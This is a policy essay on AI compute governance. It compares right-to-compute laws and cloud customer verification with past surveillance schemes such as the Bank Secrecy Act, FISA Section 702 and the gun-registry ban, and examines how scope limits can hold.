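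The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for mostly conservative state legislators, promotes a model Right to Compute Act. ALEC describes New Hampshire's House Bill 1124 as building on the model's principles and resembling Montana's law. According to the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes* (2026), the bill also invoked the state's constitutional right to privacy, which would have made it more relevant to identity checks. The bill did not become law, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) listed it in June as sent for "interim study". An Ohio House committee approved an amended right-to-compute bill on June 10, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025).

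Supporters want to make governments justify restrictions before imposing them. ALEC writes that the New Hampshire bill "flips the burden of proof from the citizen to the government". *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026), testimony from the technology trade association NetChoice, argues that rights to speak, innovate and own property now depend on access to technology. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* adds that legislators across the 50 states have considered more than 2,000 bills on AI and related technologies. A small developer can't follow them all, so a general presumption against restrictions has some appeal.

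But the presumption would protect a company with 100,000 chips as fully as a student with one. Robert Post, a free-speech scholar whom Mark and Scher cite, has criticized the use of the First Amendment to impose "a libertarian, deregulatory agenda" on ordinary economic regulation. The same criticism fits these statutes. Judges rarely apply strict scrutiny to rules about commercial equipment, because doing so would let them overturn many routine decisions by elected officials.

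### Permission to build

Open-source developers have a more practical objection, which doesn't depend on a constitutional right. They fear that identity checks will mean they need permission to build a model. Large companies can get that permission more easily, or avoid needing it by buying their own chips. Control over AI would then be concentrated in those companies and the governments that supervise them.

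Advocates of open models have made similar arguments about controls on publication. In 2024 Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a joint comment to the Commerce Department. Rozenshtein quotes its warning that export controls on model weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta has published the weights of many of its models, wrote in a 2026 manifesto that instead of centralizing superintelligence, society should "distribute it widely". He warned that people could lose freedom if governments became too powerful compared with individuals.

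A high threshold resolves the objection for most open projects. The team with 64 H100s would have to do 2,500 times as much computing to reach 10²⁶ operations, which would cost roughly $40 million to $190 million at current rental prices. Few open projects can spend that much, and those that can are mostly companies or company-backed projects with staff to handle the paperwork. The November 2026 export rule sets a much lower threshold, about 758 H100s, but restricts only companies tied to China and the other listed countries. It makes no exception for Chinese developers that give their models away, so it could still reduce the supply of open models that people elsewhere build on.

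Computing power was also concentrated in a few companies long before customer verification. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, reports that a handful of cloud companies own more than 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. She argues that Zuckerberg worries about government tyranny while ignoring the power of companies like his own. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, similarly doubt that publishing model weights is enough to democratize AI. Someone who can download a large model for free may still have to rent expensive chips to run it, and abolishing identity checks would not change who owns those chips.

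Yet that concentration makes one part of the objection stronger. Google can train a model on its own chips without any cloud provider checking who it is, while a startup that rents from Google would have to identify itself to a competitor. If the startup were foreign, section 7.308 would also have made Google collect commercially useful details of its large training runs. A rule that applied only to rentals would therefore burden challengers more than the largest companies. Regulators could avoid much of this unfairness by giving companies that own their chips the same duties, and by letting customers send details of large runs directly to the government.

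The fear of needing permission is also reasonable wherever officials or providers can refuse without giving a good reason. Officials have great power over what people build if they can deny a license for vague reasons, with no firm deadline and no court review, which were the defects the judges found in *Bernstein*. A provider has little such power if it must accept any customer who passes a simple identity check. Goodman suggests borrowing from the rules for telephone companies and other utilities, which often have to serve customers without discrimination. If such a duty were combined with verification, a provider could ask an open-source team who they are, but could not turn them away because it disliked their project or wanted to sell a competing model.

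## How monitoring schemes grow beyond their first purpose

Many objections to chip tracking and customer verification concern what these measures might become. An identity check might turn into a licensing requirement, or a location check into a way to shut chips off. Supporters call this speculation. Critics reply that governments have expanded monitoring schemes before, and they tend to cite bank reports, wiretaps, foreign-intelligence surveillance and license-plate cameras. These schemes did grow, but for different reasons, and only some of those reasons apply to AI chips.

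### Four kinds of growth

"Mission creep" means the growth of a monitoring scheme beyond its original limits. A scheme can grow:

- in purpose, when officials search files meant for catching hackers to find tax evaders
- in population, when it covers more people or companies
- in data, when it collects more about each of them or keeps the records longer
- in access, when more agencies, companies or thieves can see the records

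When a legislature votes to add a purpose to a monitoring scheme, the decision may be a mistake, but voters can see it. When officials or a company quietly start using existing records or powers in a new way, the public may not find out for years. Some cases fall between these two, such as when an agency announces that an old law covers a new industry, or when inflation lowers the real value of a dollar threshold until the rule covers people nobody had in mind.

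### Why one step can make the next more likely

A slippery slope argument opposes a measure because of what it may lead to. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines a slippery slope broadly as any case in which a decision that a person might welcome makes it materially more likely that others will later make one that person opposes.

Volokh's main example is a gun registry. Without one, police would have to search every home to confiscate guns, which would be expensive, unpopular and, in the United States, unconstitutional. A registry gives police the addresses of registered owners and may also give them probable cause to search those homes. This makes confiscation cheaper and legally easier, even if the registry doesn't change anyone's opinion of guns. Volokh notes that confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia. He thinks the registries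 probably helped, but admits that nobody can be sure.

He uses invented numbers to show how voters can end up with a policy they would have rejected at the start. Suppose a city is considering street cameras. Of its voters, 20 percent oppose any cameras, 20 percent would accept them only without face recognition or permanent archives, and 60 percent want both of those features. But 30 percent of each of the last two groups think cameras cost too much. A proposal for the full system gets 60 × 0.7 = 42 percent and fails. A proposal for plain cameras also wins votes from the second group, so it gets 14 + 42 = 56 percent and passes. Once the city has paid for the cameras, adding the extra features costs almost nothing, so all 60 percent vote for them and the city ends up with the full system.

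A list of exported chips could expand in the same way. Once the Commerce Department has paid for landmark servers and recorded each chip's owner, adding the name of everyone who rents the chip would cost much less than building a system to track renters from scratch. Verified customer files would likewise make it cheap to require reports about those customers.

Volokh also describes an "enforcement need" slope. Some people may think a ban on marijuana is slightly unwise but think it worse for everyone to ignore an existing ban. They would vote against the ban but for harsher enforcement once it passed. Similarly, a cloud computing rule that covers only large rentals gives customers an incentive to split their orders, and the splitting then becomes a reason to check small customers too.

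The argument is a fallacy if it treats the later step as inevitable, or assumes that nobody can stop halfway because no sharp line separates the two steps. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, another legal analysis, points out that a sound version claims only that the first step makes the second more likely. The argument becomes a forecast when it names the mechanism and gives some idea of the odds. Volokh lists six routes from registration to confiscation and thinks only two are fairly plausible, those in which the registry makes confiscation cheaper or legally easier. He also accepts that societies have to take some of these risks, since even creating a police force could lead to a police state.

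A prediction becomes less likely with each additional step it depends on. To get from a location check to general surveillance, the government might have to record who rents each chip, extend the rule to chips inside the United States, include small users, and then inspect their work. If each step had an even chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of all four would be 1 in 16, or about 6 percent. That could still be too high for a harm this serious, but it is too low to support the claim that location checks will lead to general surveillance.

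A first step is safer when the law firmly blocks the last one. In *Slippery Slope June*, a later serialization of his article, Volokh notes that he wrote it before the Supreme Court held gun confiscation unconstitutional in 2008. Federal law also bars a national gun registry. People who rent computing power have no comparable constitutional right, so they have more reason to worry about first steps than gun owners do.

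### Bank reports and a threshold that never moved

The Bank Secrecy Act grew partly because officials left one number alone. Banks have had to report cash transactions over $10,000 since 1972, according to America's Credit Unions' *Updated CTR/SAR thresholds would be 'targeted, commonsense regulatory reform'*. The US consumer price index averaged 41.8 that year and about 322 in 2025, so a threshold with the same buying power would now be:

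**$10,000 × 322 ÷ 41.8 ≈ $77,000**

The $10,000 that triggers a report today buys what about $1,300 bought in 1972. Anthony, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that $10,000 would have paid for two Corvettes then. The Supreme Court upheld the reports as covering "abnormally large" transactions, but selling a used pickup for cash can now trigger one.

Banks filed about 21.5 million of these cash reports in 2025, or roughly 59,000 a day, according to the House Financial Services Committee (2026). They filed another 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, which are required when a transaction looks wrong, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2024 that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4 percent of the cash reports. At that rate, more than 20 million of the 2025 cash reports would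 go unread. These figures don't show whether the rest help catch enough crime to be worthwhile.

The scheme also grew through public decisions. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress added counterterrorism to its purposes and required banks to verify their customers' identities. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) lists casinos, insurers, mortgage companies and money services businesses alongside banks in its notice of a 2026 reform.

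FinCEN can order a lower reporting threshold for cash transactions in a particular area. Near the southwest border, it made some money services businesses report cash transactions of more than $200, then raised the threshold to $1,000 in September 2025, according to PolicyRisk (2025), a site that summarizes federal rules. A follow-up order ran from March to September 2026, and PolicyRisk notes that businesses had to check identification even for customers they knew.

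Recent proposals would shrink the scheme. ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) describes a Senate bill that would raise the cash threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. That is still less than half of $77,000. FinCEN's director told lawmakers in July 2026 that officials might raise the thresholds, as Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, reported, but the agency had left this out of its reform proposal. In October FinCEN dropped a plan to make banks report large transfers involving certain cryptocurrency wallets, according to PolicyRisk's *Crossing Borders With Cash?*

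Inflation took 53 years to cut the real value of the $10,000 threshold by a factor of 7.7. If the computing power used in frontier training runs keeps growing fivefold each year, a fixed computing threshold would fall behind by the same factor in about 15 months.

### Wiretaps built into the network

In the early 1990s, phone companies were installing digital equipment that the FBI found hard to tap. Congress responded in 1994 with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which required phone companies to design their networks to allow court-ordered wiretaps. The act authorized $500 million to help pay for the changes. It didn't change whom the police could tap or what they had to show a judge, and it left out "information services", a category that then included email and internet access.

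People then began making calls over the internet. In 2004 the Justice Department and its agencies asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to extend the 1994 act, and in 2005 the FCC applied it to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect to the ordinary phone network. The FCC relied on a clause about services that replace a substantial part of local phone service. Universities and others sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the extension 2–1 in 2006. The FCC acted in public and took comments, but Congress never voted to include the internet. The FBI later sought a new law to cover messaging apps and social networks, which Congress did not pass.

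In 2024 investigators discovered that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into American phone companies. The White House later counted at least nine companies as victims. The FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency announced that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance requests. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of wiretap targets to learn which of its spies the FBI had found.

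No official had approved this growth in access. The breach is good evidence that a compulsory access point attracts skilled attackers and that large companies can't always protect it. But the hackers also got into ordinary network equipment and could have stolen many of the call records without CALEA. The act had required carriers to provide access for three decades when the FCC, in January 2025, read it broadly and ruled that it also obliged them to secure their networks against such intrusions. The FCC withdrew the ruling that November, under new leadership.

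### Section 702 and the data center

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a warrant for each target. Congress passed it in 2008 to deal with terrorism and other foreign threats. A special court approves the general procedures once a year. Agencies also collect the messages Americans send to these targets.

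*Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* (2026) reports that the number of targets under FISA Section 702 rose from 89,138 in 2013 to 291,824 in 2024. Goitein works for the Brennan Center, which campaigns for limits on the law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the official estimate for 2025 as 349,823, almost four times the 2013 figure.

The 2024 expansion of Section 702 is especially relevant to cloud computing. The law already covered phone companies, email services and companies that offer storage or processing to the public. In 2023 the surveillance court ruled that it did not cover one type of company, whose identity remains secret. NCJA's *Privacy Advocates Dispute Data Center Provision in Wiretap Bill*, summarizing a New York Times report, traces the 2024 change to a dispute over whether a data center had to comply.

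The Biden administration asked Congress to change the definition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), it now includes any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to send or store communications. Congress exempted homes, restaurants, hotels and community facilities. Goitein argues that the wording still covers barber shops, gyms and office landlords. She adds that the drafters kept it vague to conceal which company was at issue, and released the text three days before the House voted.

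The text of the change goes much further than its apparent aim. The Senate Intelligence Committee called the change a "technical modification" in a statement printed in the Congressional Record (2024). That may fairly describe the aim, since ZwillGen's *FISA 702 Reauthorization Amendments* (2024), a law firm's analysis, also says the goal was to overrule the surveillance courts' reading of the definition. The administration promised to use the change only for the type of company in the dispute, but Goitein points out that this promise doesn't bind later administrations.

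The same 2024 law added drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence. It also let agencies search the collected data to vet foreigners who want to travel to the United States, even if nobody suspects them of anything. The law made these extensions of purpose openly, while the FBI's searches for Americans were closer to quiet reuse of the data. In 2020 its agents ran 141 searches for people who had protested the police killing of George Floyd, and on another occasion they searched for 19,000 donors to a political campaign. In March 2022 the government reported more than 278,000 improper searches to the court. From 2018 to 2024 the FBI needed a court order to view results in a small class of criminal cases. Goitein finds that such cases arose at least 100 times and that the FBI never got an order.

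Surveillance under Section 702 has also narrowed in some ways. Congress permanently banned "abouts" collection, in which agencies gathered messages that merely mentioned a target. The FBI's reported searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, after the bureau tightened its training and approval rules and Congress wrote them into law. The drop is encouraging, although the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had used at least one search tool in 2024 without logging the searches.

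Section 702 of FISA lapsed on June 12, 2026, for the first time since 2008 according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). Surveillance has continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain valid until they expire, and the FISA court reportedly approved a year of collection in March. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the end date of that approval as March 17, 2027.

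Leading members of both parties want to renew the law first. The government has a strong argument for renewal, saying that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected this way (Michigan Public, 2026). In mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to put the renewal in the annual defense bill, which may also include the Chip Security Act.

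### License-plate readers

Police departments first used automatic license-plate readers mainly to find stolen cars and wanted vehicles. The cameras photograph every plate that passes, so they recorded ordinary drivers from the start. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* estimates that Flock Safety, one of several suppliers, now runs about 120,000 cameras nationwide.

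More people now have access to license plate readers, which are used for more purposes and collect more data than at first. The Reason Foundation reports that federal immigration officers got informal access to camera networks in states whose laws forbid it, and that a Kansas police chief used the system to stalk his former girlfriend. Schneier (2026), in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, cites records reviewed by the news site 404 Media showing that police had used Flock cameras at least hundreds of times to search for people instead of cars, by describing their clothes or build. Some searches mentioned race or signs of political affiliation.

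Hundreds of searches is a small number for a network that size, and nobody has published a rate of abuse. The way the system changed matters more. A local council that had approved plate readers could end up with cameras able to search for a person on a skateboard, because the supplier had improved its software.

Dozens of cities have since canceled their Flock contracts amid public anger, and Congress is considering funding cuts, according to Laperruque's *Unless Flock is Reined In, Mass Video Surveillance Will Grow* (2026). Flock cut its default retention period from 30 days to seven, but EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) notes that the shorter period is optional.

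Nvidia could change what its Fleet Intelligence tool reports in much the same way. But unlike drivers passing a camera, the data centers that use it are businesses with lawyers and can read a contract before signing it.

### The growth and retreat of AI chip controls

Export controls on AI chips have expanded and contracted several times in four years. They began from a narrow position. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that its rules did not cover rented computing power, and it took a similar view of foreigners who used software on an American server without downloading it.

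The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first AI chip rules on October 7, 2022. They covered only chips that were very fast and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the rules to such chips by dropping the data-exchange test.

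That change also covered Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, which is just over the performance threshold, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China. Within about a year, a rule aimed at data centers also applied to home computer hardware, at least for Chinese buyers.

The 2023 rules covered more countries and products, as the title of Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* indicates. A Chinese company's subsidiary in a permitted country also needed a license, which BIS confirmed in May 2026 after later changes had left doubt, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

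The largest expansion never took full effect. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the weights of some AI models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries that accepted security conditions. Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments.

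Two more retreats from export controls followed. In November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended for one year a rule that extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) replaced a presumption that officials would refuse certain sales to China with a case-by-case review. But the revision also requires recipients to screen their remote users, so BIS was allowing more sales in return for more monitoring.

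The November 2026 rule on remote access added customer checks and license requirements, but it also formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend toward expansion, but describes the progress as "in fits and starts".

Most of this growth was a response to ways companies had found around the previous rule: a redesigned chip, a foreign subsidiary, a rented server. This fits Volokh's enforcement-need mechanism well. The controls now cover more companies and require more information about them, but BIS still justifies them by the need to keep computing power from China and other restricted countries, and it has not turned them into a general register of computer users.

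### Schemes that stayed narrow

These examples can't show how often monitoring schemes grow, because critics chose most of them for having grown. Few people write about a scheme that the same office has used in the same way for 30 years. A fair estimate would need a list of schemes compiled before their outcomes were known, and nobody seems to have made one.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has stayed close to its original limits. Since 1997 it has required member countries to declare plants that handle listed chemicals above set quantities, and international inspectors visit some of them. Many of those chemicals have ordinary uses in products such as pesticides and inks, so inspectors have to tell harmless activity from dangerous activity, much as someone monitoring AI training runs would. The lists did not change until 2019, when members voted to add the Novichok nerve agents after an assassination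 attempt in England. The treaty lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of another, but no member did so in its first 25 years. Its records concern plants and chemicals more than people, so they are of little use for collecting taxes or enforcing immigration law.

An American program for protecting chemical sites from terrorists shrank. It began in 2007, and in 2008 it provisionally classed about 7,000 sites as high-risk. By July 2023, when Congress let its legal authority lapse, it covered about 3,200. But its terrorist-watchlist checks expanded, starting in 2019, to staff at lower-risk sites.

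### What predicts growth

| Scheme | First scope | Later scope | Main cause of growth | Retreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Secrecy Act | Cash transactions worth about $77,000 in today's money | Cash over $10,000; more industries; counterterrorism | Inflation; the 2001 attacks | Crypto-wallet plan dropped |
| CALEA | Phone networks | Broadband and internet calls | Calls moved online | No law for messaging apps |
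| Section 702 | 89,138 targets in 2013 | 349,823 targets in 2025; more companies; drug trafficking | A lost court case; cheap searches | Fewer FBI searches; lapse in 2026 |
| Plate readers | Stolen and wanted cars | Searches for people; immigration enforcement | Software updates and shared networks | Canceled contracts |
| AI chip controls | Fast chips going to China | More chips, countries and remote users | Ways around earlier rules | AI Diffusion Rule rescinded |
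| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declared plants and listed chemicals | Novichok agents added | A poisoning | None needed |

A fixed threshold is the most predictable source of growth, because more cases can come to exceed it without anyone deciding to widen the scheme. Schemes also grow in response to evasion. When people can avoid a rule by moving to a service it doesn't cover, officials must either extend the rule or let it fail, and they extended both CALEA and the chip controls.

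Searchable records about named people seem to lead agencies to quietly reuse them for new purposes, especially when an officer can search them without asking anyone outside the agency. The FBI's Section 702 searches and license plate readers fit this pattern. Fewer people want to reuse records about chemical plants.

Industry opposition helps limit these schemes, but it isn't reliable. Chipmakers and allied governments helped defeat the AI Diffusion Rule within four months, while banks have complained about the $10,000 reporting threshold for years without getting it changed. Ordinary customers are even less likely to organize, because each of them bears little of the burden.

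By these standards, the Commerce Department's 2024 identity program would have been the cloud proposal most likely to expand beyond its first purpose. It would have created years of access records under verified names, and a hacker could have avoided it by renting abroad. The November 2026 rule is less attractive for reuse because it mostly produces information about companies, but evasion will probably pressure BIS to lower the rule's threshold or require deeper ownership checks. A ping that reports only whether a chip could be in China gives other agencies little to use. The list of owners and users behind the ping is the part most likely to be used for other purposes, such as the treaty verification that Rehman proposed.

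## Which limits on scope can hold

Most of the schemes that expanded had limits on their scope at the start. A limit protects people only while it is hard to remove, which depends on what a government would have to do to remove it and whether the public would notice.

### Thresholds that move by themselves

Regulators can set a threshold by the performance of a single chip, by the total capacity one customer has at once (as the November 2026 export rule does), or by the number of operations in a whole training run.

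An agency can often change these numbers without asking the legislature. In January 2026, BIS relaxed its license reviews for chips under 21,000 TPP, such as Nvidia's H200, by publishing a rule in the Federal Register. It could tighten a limit the same way. Exporters' lawyers would notice immediately, but they might have little time to object, since the November rule took effect three days after BIS issued it.

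A fixed threshold can also drift without anyone changing it, as the $10,000 bank-reporting threshold did. Suppose a law covers anyone who has as much computing capacity as $20 million buys today, and states that capacity in TPP. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips rose by about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. If that continues, the cost of reaching the threshold after *n* years will be:

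**cost = $20 million ÷ 1.49ⁿ**

Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36 to 66 percent a year, which makes a large difference over eight years:

| Yearly improvement | Cost today | After four years | After eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | $20 million | $5.8 million | $1.7 million |
| 49% | $20 million | $4.1 million | $820,000 |
| 66% | $20 million | $2.6 million | $350,000 |

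The November rule's limit of 12,000,000 TPP, for example, equals about 758 H100s, which cost $19.7 million at the 2025 price that Epoch AI uses. Chips sold at the end of 2025 gave much more capacity per dollar on average, so the same capacity would have cost about $8.6 million. If rents fell at the rate in the table's middle row, renting that capacity in eight years would cost $33,000 to $160,000 a month, which a university laboratory or a small startup might well spend.

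Chip-performance limits will affect ordinary people soonest, because each new generation of home hardware is faster. The RTX 4090 gaming card exceeded the 4,800 TPP export threshold in 2022. Limits on training computation will take much longer to reach ordinary people. If computation per dollar grows 49 percent a year, the rental cost of 10²⁶ operations would take nine to 13 years to fall to $1 million. But training limits cover more companies each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and that 81 will have passed 10²⁶.

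The European Union's AI Act uses the lower of those figures as a threshold to identify models that may pose "systemic risk". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the Act allows updates to the threshold but contains no formula for making them automatically. The European Commission can change the number without full approval from the European Parliament, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). This makes it easier to raise a threshold that has become too low, but also easier to lower one.

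One remedy for drift is to raise the threshold in line with performance per dollar. After four years, the $20 million threshold would then allow 4.9 times as much computing capacity. If algorithms also improved threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a customer just below the raised threshold could do work that would take about 400 times the original capacity today. Even with a fixed threshold, the customer could do work that would take 81 times that capacity today.

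Ordinary users therefore need a threshold that rises, while officials worried about dangerous training need one that falls, so no formula can satisfy both. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the same trade-off, calling a threshold below the frontier the most cautious choice but one that may burden developers unnecessarily. A legislature can at least keep the rule from reaching smaller developers without a vote by adding a minimum cost. California's vetoed bill did this by covering only models that cost more than $100 million, a figure lawmakers would have had to vote to lower.

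### Did the ban on a gun registry hold?

A legislature can also let an agency hold information but forbid a particular use of it. The longest American test of such a ban concerns guns. The Gun Control Act of 1968 left sales records with dealers. When police find a gun at a crime scene, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) asks the manufacturer who bought it, then asks each later seller in turn until it identifies the first retail customer.

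In 1978 ATF proposed that dealers send it quarterly reports of most sales, without the names of retail buyers. Gun owners feared a registry, and Congress banned spending on the plan or on centralizing dealers' records. Congress renewed the ban for decades and then made it permanent. In 1986 it also barred new regulations establishing "any system of registration of firearms, firearms owners, or firearms transactions or dispositions". The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Federal Gun Registry Prohibitions and ATF Record Retention Requirements* (2024) counts four such provisions in federal law. They don't cover machine guns and a few other weapons, which ATF does register.

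But the law requires a dealer who closes without a successor to send all sales records to ATF, which has scanned them since 2006. The collection more than quadrupled from 297 million images in May 2016, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to about 1.3 billion in June 2025, according to ATF's *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026). The number of images doesn't equal the number of guns or owners, since some sales fill several pages and some pages list several sales.

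Congress has separately forbidden ATF to retrieve these records electronically by name. ATF therefore stores them as images without machine-readable text, and staff find the right page by the dealer's license number and the gun's serial number. Steven Dettelbach, then ATF's director, said in 2024 that "we pay somebody to take out search function" from the agency's document software. *Congress Banned a Gun Registry; AI Inference May Render the Prohibition Obsolete* (Schlangen 2026), a student working paper, argues that the missing search function is only a setting. It adds that AI could link names to guns across several government databases without anyone building a formal registry, though it doesn't claim that any agency has done this.

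GAO's *Firearms Data* (2016) examined four ATF systems and found that the scanned archive complied with the ban on centralizing records, but two other systems had at times violated it. One kept electronic records from closed businesses on a single ATF server, and the other was a program that ran from 2007 to 2009. ATF deleted both sets of data in March 2016, during the audit.

Members of Congress (2026) called the scanned archive an "illegal, digital, searchable gun registry" in a letter to ATF that February, and complained that the agency had for months ignored their questions about how many records it held. The archive is searchable by serial number, but the letter contains no evidence that anyone can search it by name. In May the chairman of a House subcommittee accused ATF of repeatedly breaking a different ban, on releasing gun trace results, according to the House Oversight Committee's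 *Higgins Opens Hearing on Privacy Protections and the Second Amendment*.

The ban has mostly held. Forty years later, nobody has shown that federal officials can type in an ordinary citizen's name and get a list of that person's guns, but officials have gathered much of what they would need to make that possible. Congress would have to repeal several laws to undo the ban openly, which everyone would notice, but ATF could secretly and illegally get around it by running text-recognition software on the images. Outsiders might not find out until the next audit, and ATF's 2026 proposal still cited the one from 2016.

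Cloud customers would probably get less protection from a similar ban. Gun owners have wealthy organizations and many allies in Congress, who watch ATF closely. The gun laws also forbid specific acts and bar funding for them, while in the Chip Security Act's kill-switch clause, Congress only declines to require a kill switch. A stronger ban for computing would stop officials from searching for renters' names and from collecting them centrally.

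### Deletion, court orders, audits and expiry dates

Once an agency has destroyed a record, no later government can misuse it. When someone passes a gun background check, the law requires the FBI to destroy their identifying information within 24 hours. A new law could end that duty, but it wouldn't bring back records already destroyed.

Deletion duties are weaker when an agency sets them for itself. Since 1968, ATF has twice changed how long gun dealers must keep sales records. It cut the period from permanent to 20 years in 1985, then in 2022 extended it to as long as the dealer stays in business, in a rule mainly about gun parts and homemade guns. It now proposes a limit of 20 or 30 years for both dealers' records and its own archive. ATF's *Modernize* page, updated on November 16, 2026, still lists this as a proposal.

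The dispute over that proposal also shows why rules requiring deletion are hard to win. In the 2024 fiscal year, 49,920 successful traces relied on records more than 20 years old, about 11 percent of the total. Parsons (2026), in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, written for a website run by the gun-control group Everytown, objects to losing roughly that many traces a year. Deleting cloud records would meet the same objection, because an old access log will occasionally help solve a crime.

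Agencies can also fail to delete data on time. ATF's policy was to remove certain details from reports of multiple handgun sales after two years if nobody had traced the gun. GAO found more than 10,000 names that the agency should already have deleted. ATF removed them, but then a lawsuit required it to preserve such records, which interrupted deletions until 2019. A law requiring the deletion of cloud records would have to specify what happens during a lawsuit, or a single case could preserve every customer's file.

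Officials can more easily evade a court-order requirement if they already have the data. The FBI already had the data when it ran some Section 702 searches without the required orders. If a cloud provider holds the data instead, the provider can refuse to release it until officials show a court order. A government that wanted to avoid judges would then need a new law or the provider's cooperation.

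Audits help other limits work by exposing violations, though they don't stop misuse directly. They need to be regular. GAO's *Federal Firearms Licensee Data*, a 1996 audit, found that the two systems it reviewed complied with the spending ban, and GAO's next major review of the subject came 20 years later. A government that wants less scrutiny can simply not ask for another audit, and few people would notice. A missing audit would be obvious if the law required one every two years, with published results.

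An expiry date forces a government to act if it wants to keep a power. The 1994 federal ban on assault weapons expired after ten years because Congress didn't renew it. Its record-keeping duties ended too, although ATF was still proposing in 2026 to remove them from its rule book. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but surveillance continued under orders already in force. An expiry clause for a chip registry should therefore cover existing records and any continuing orders, as well as the power to collect more. Congress could still renew that power in a defense bill hundreds of pages long, where the vote would be public but easy to miss.

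### Who should hold the records

If hundreds of cloud providers each keep their own customer files, an official has to approach them one at a time, and each can object. Separately held records can still be checked quickly, as in gun tracing. In 2016, a group of 35 manufacturers, importers and wholesalers kept records of 290 million guns on servers at their own sites, where ATF could look up a gun at any hour. ATF used the system for 130,982 traces in the 2015 fiscal year, about 35 percent of all its traces, according to GAO.

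ATF owned most of those servers, but its analysts could search them only by serial number and had to log in to each company's separately. A cloud version could let an investigator look up one customer's name from the IP address and time of an attack, without letting anyone search a journalist's name to find the servers she rents. To allow searches by name, a government would have to make hundreds of companies alter their systems, and some would probably complain publicly.

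This arrangement is weakest when a company closes. The electronic records that ATF wrongly put on its own server came from companies that had used this system and then gone out of business. Small cloud hosts also close, so a customer-verification law should require a failing host to destroy its files or pass them to another private custodian. Provider custody also has an unavoidable limit, because a provider can disclose only what it knows. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that President Biden's AI order assumed cloud providers could recognize and report the training runs that mattered, and that nobody had verified that assumption.

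A third party, such as the BIS-certified body that CSET proposed for location checks, could hold one list and answer officials' questions with only "yes" or "no". It could also publish how many questions it receives. But a single court order or break-in could expose the entire list, and a company that depends on a government certificate may be reluctant to resist the government, so a law would have to ban demands for the whole list.

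When the state holds the records, officials can often reuse them by changing an internal policy, and outsiders may not hear of it. BIS already receives some customer information directly. To get a license for sales to China under the January rule, exporters must describe how the recipient screens its customers and list intended remote users in Belarus, China, Cuba and several other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Those lists of users are short and tied to particular exports, so they would be much less useful for other purposes than a state register of everyone who rents a server.

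### Proofs that reveal only the answer

Technical limits could keep some information from reaching an official. An export official needs to know whether a chip is inside the permitted region, but an ordinary ping also gives the chip's rough maximum distance from a landmark server. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a chip with a secure processor could measure that distance itself and sign only a statement that the chip is "in an allowable area".

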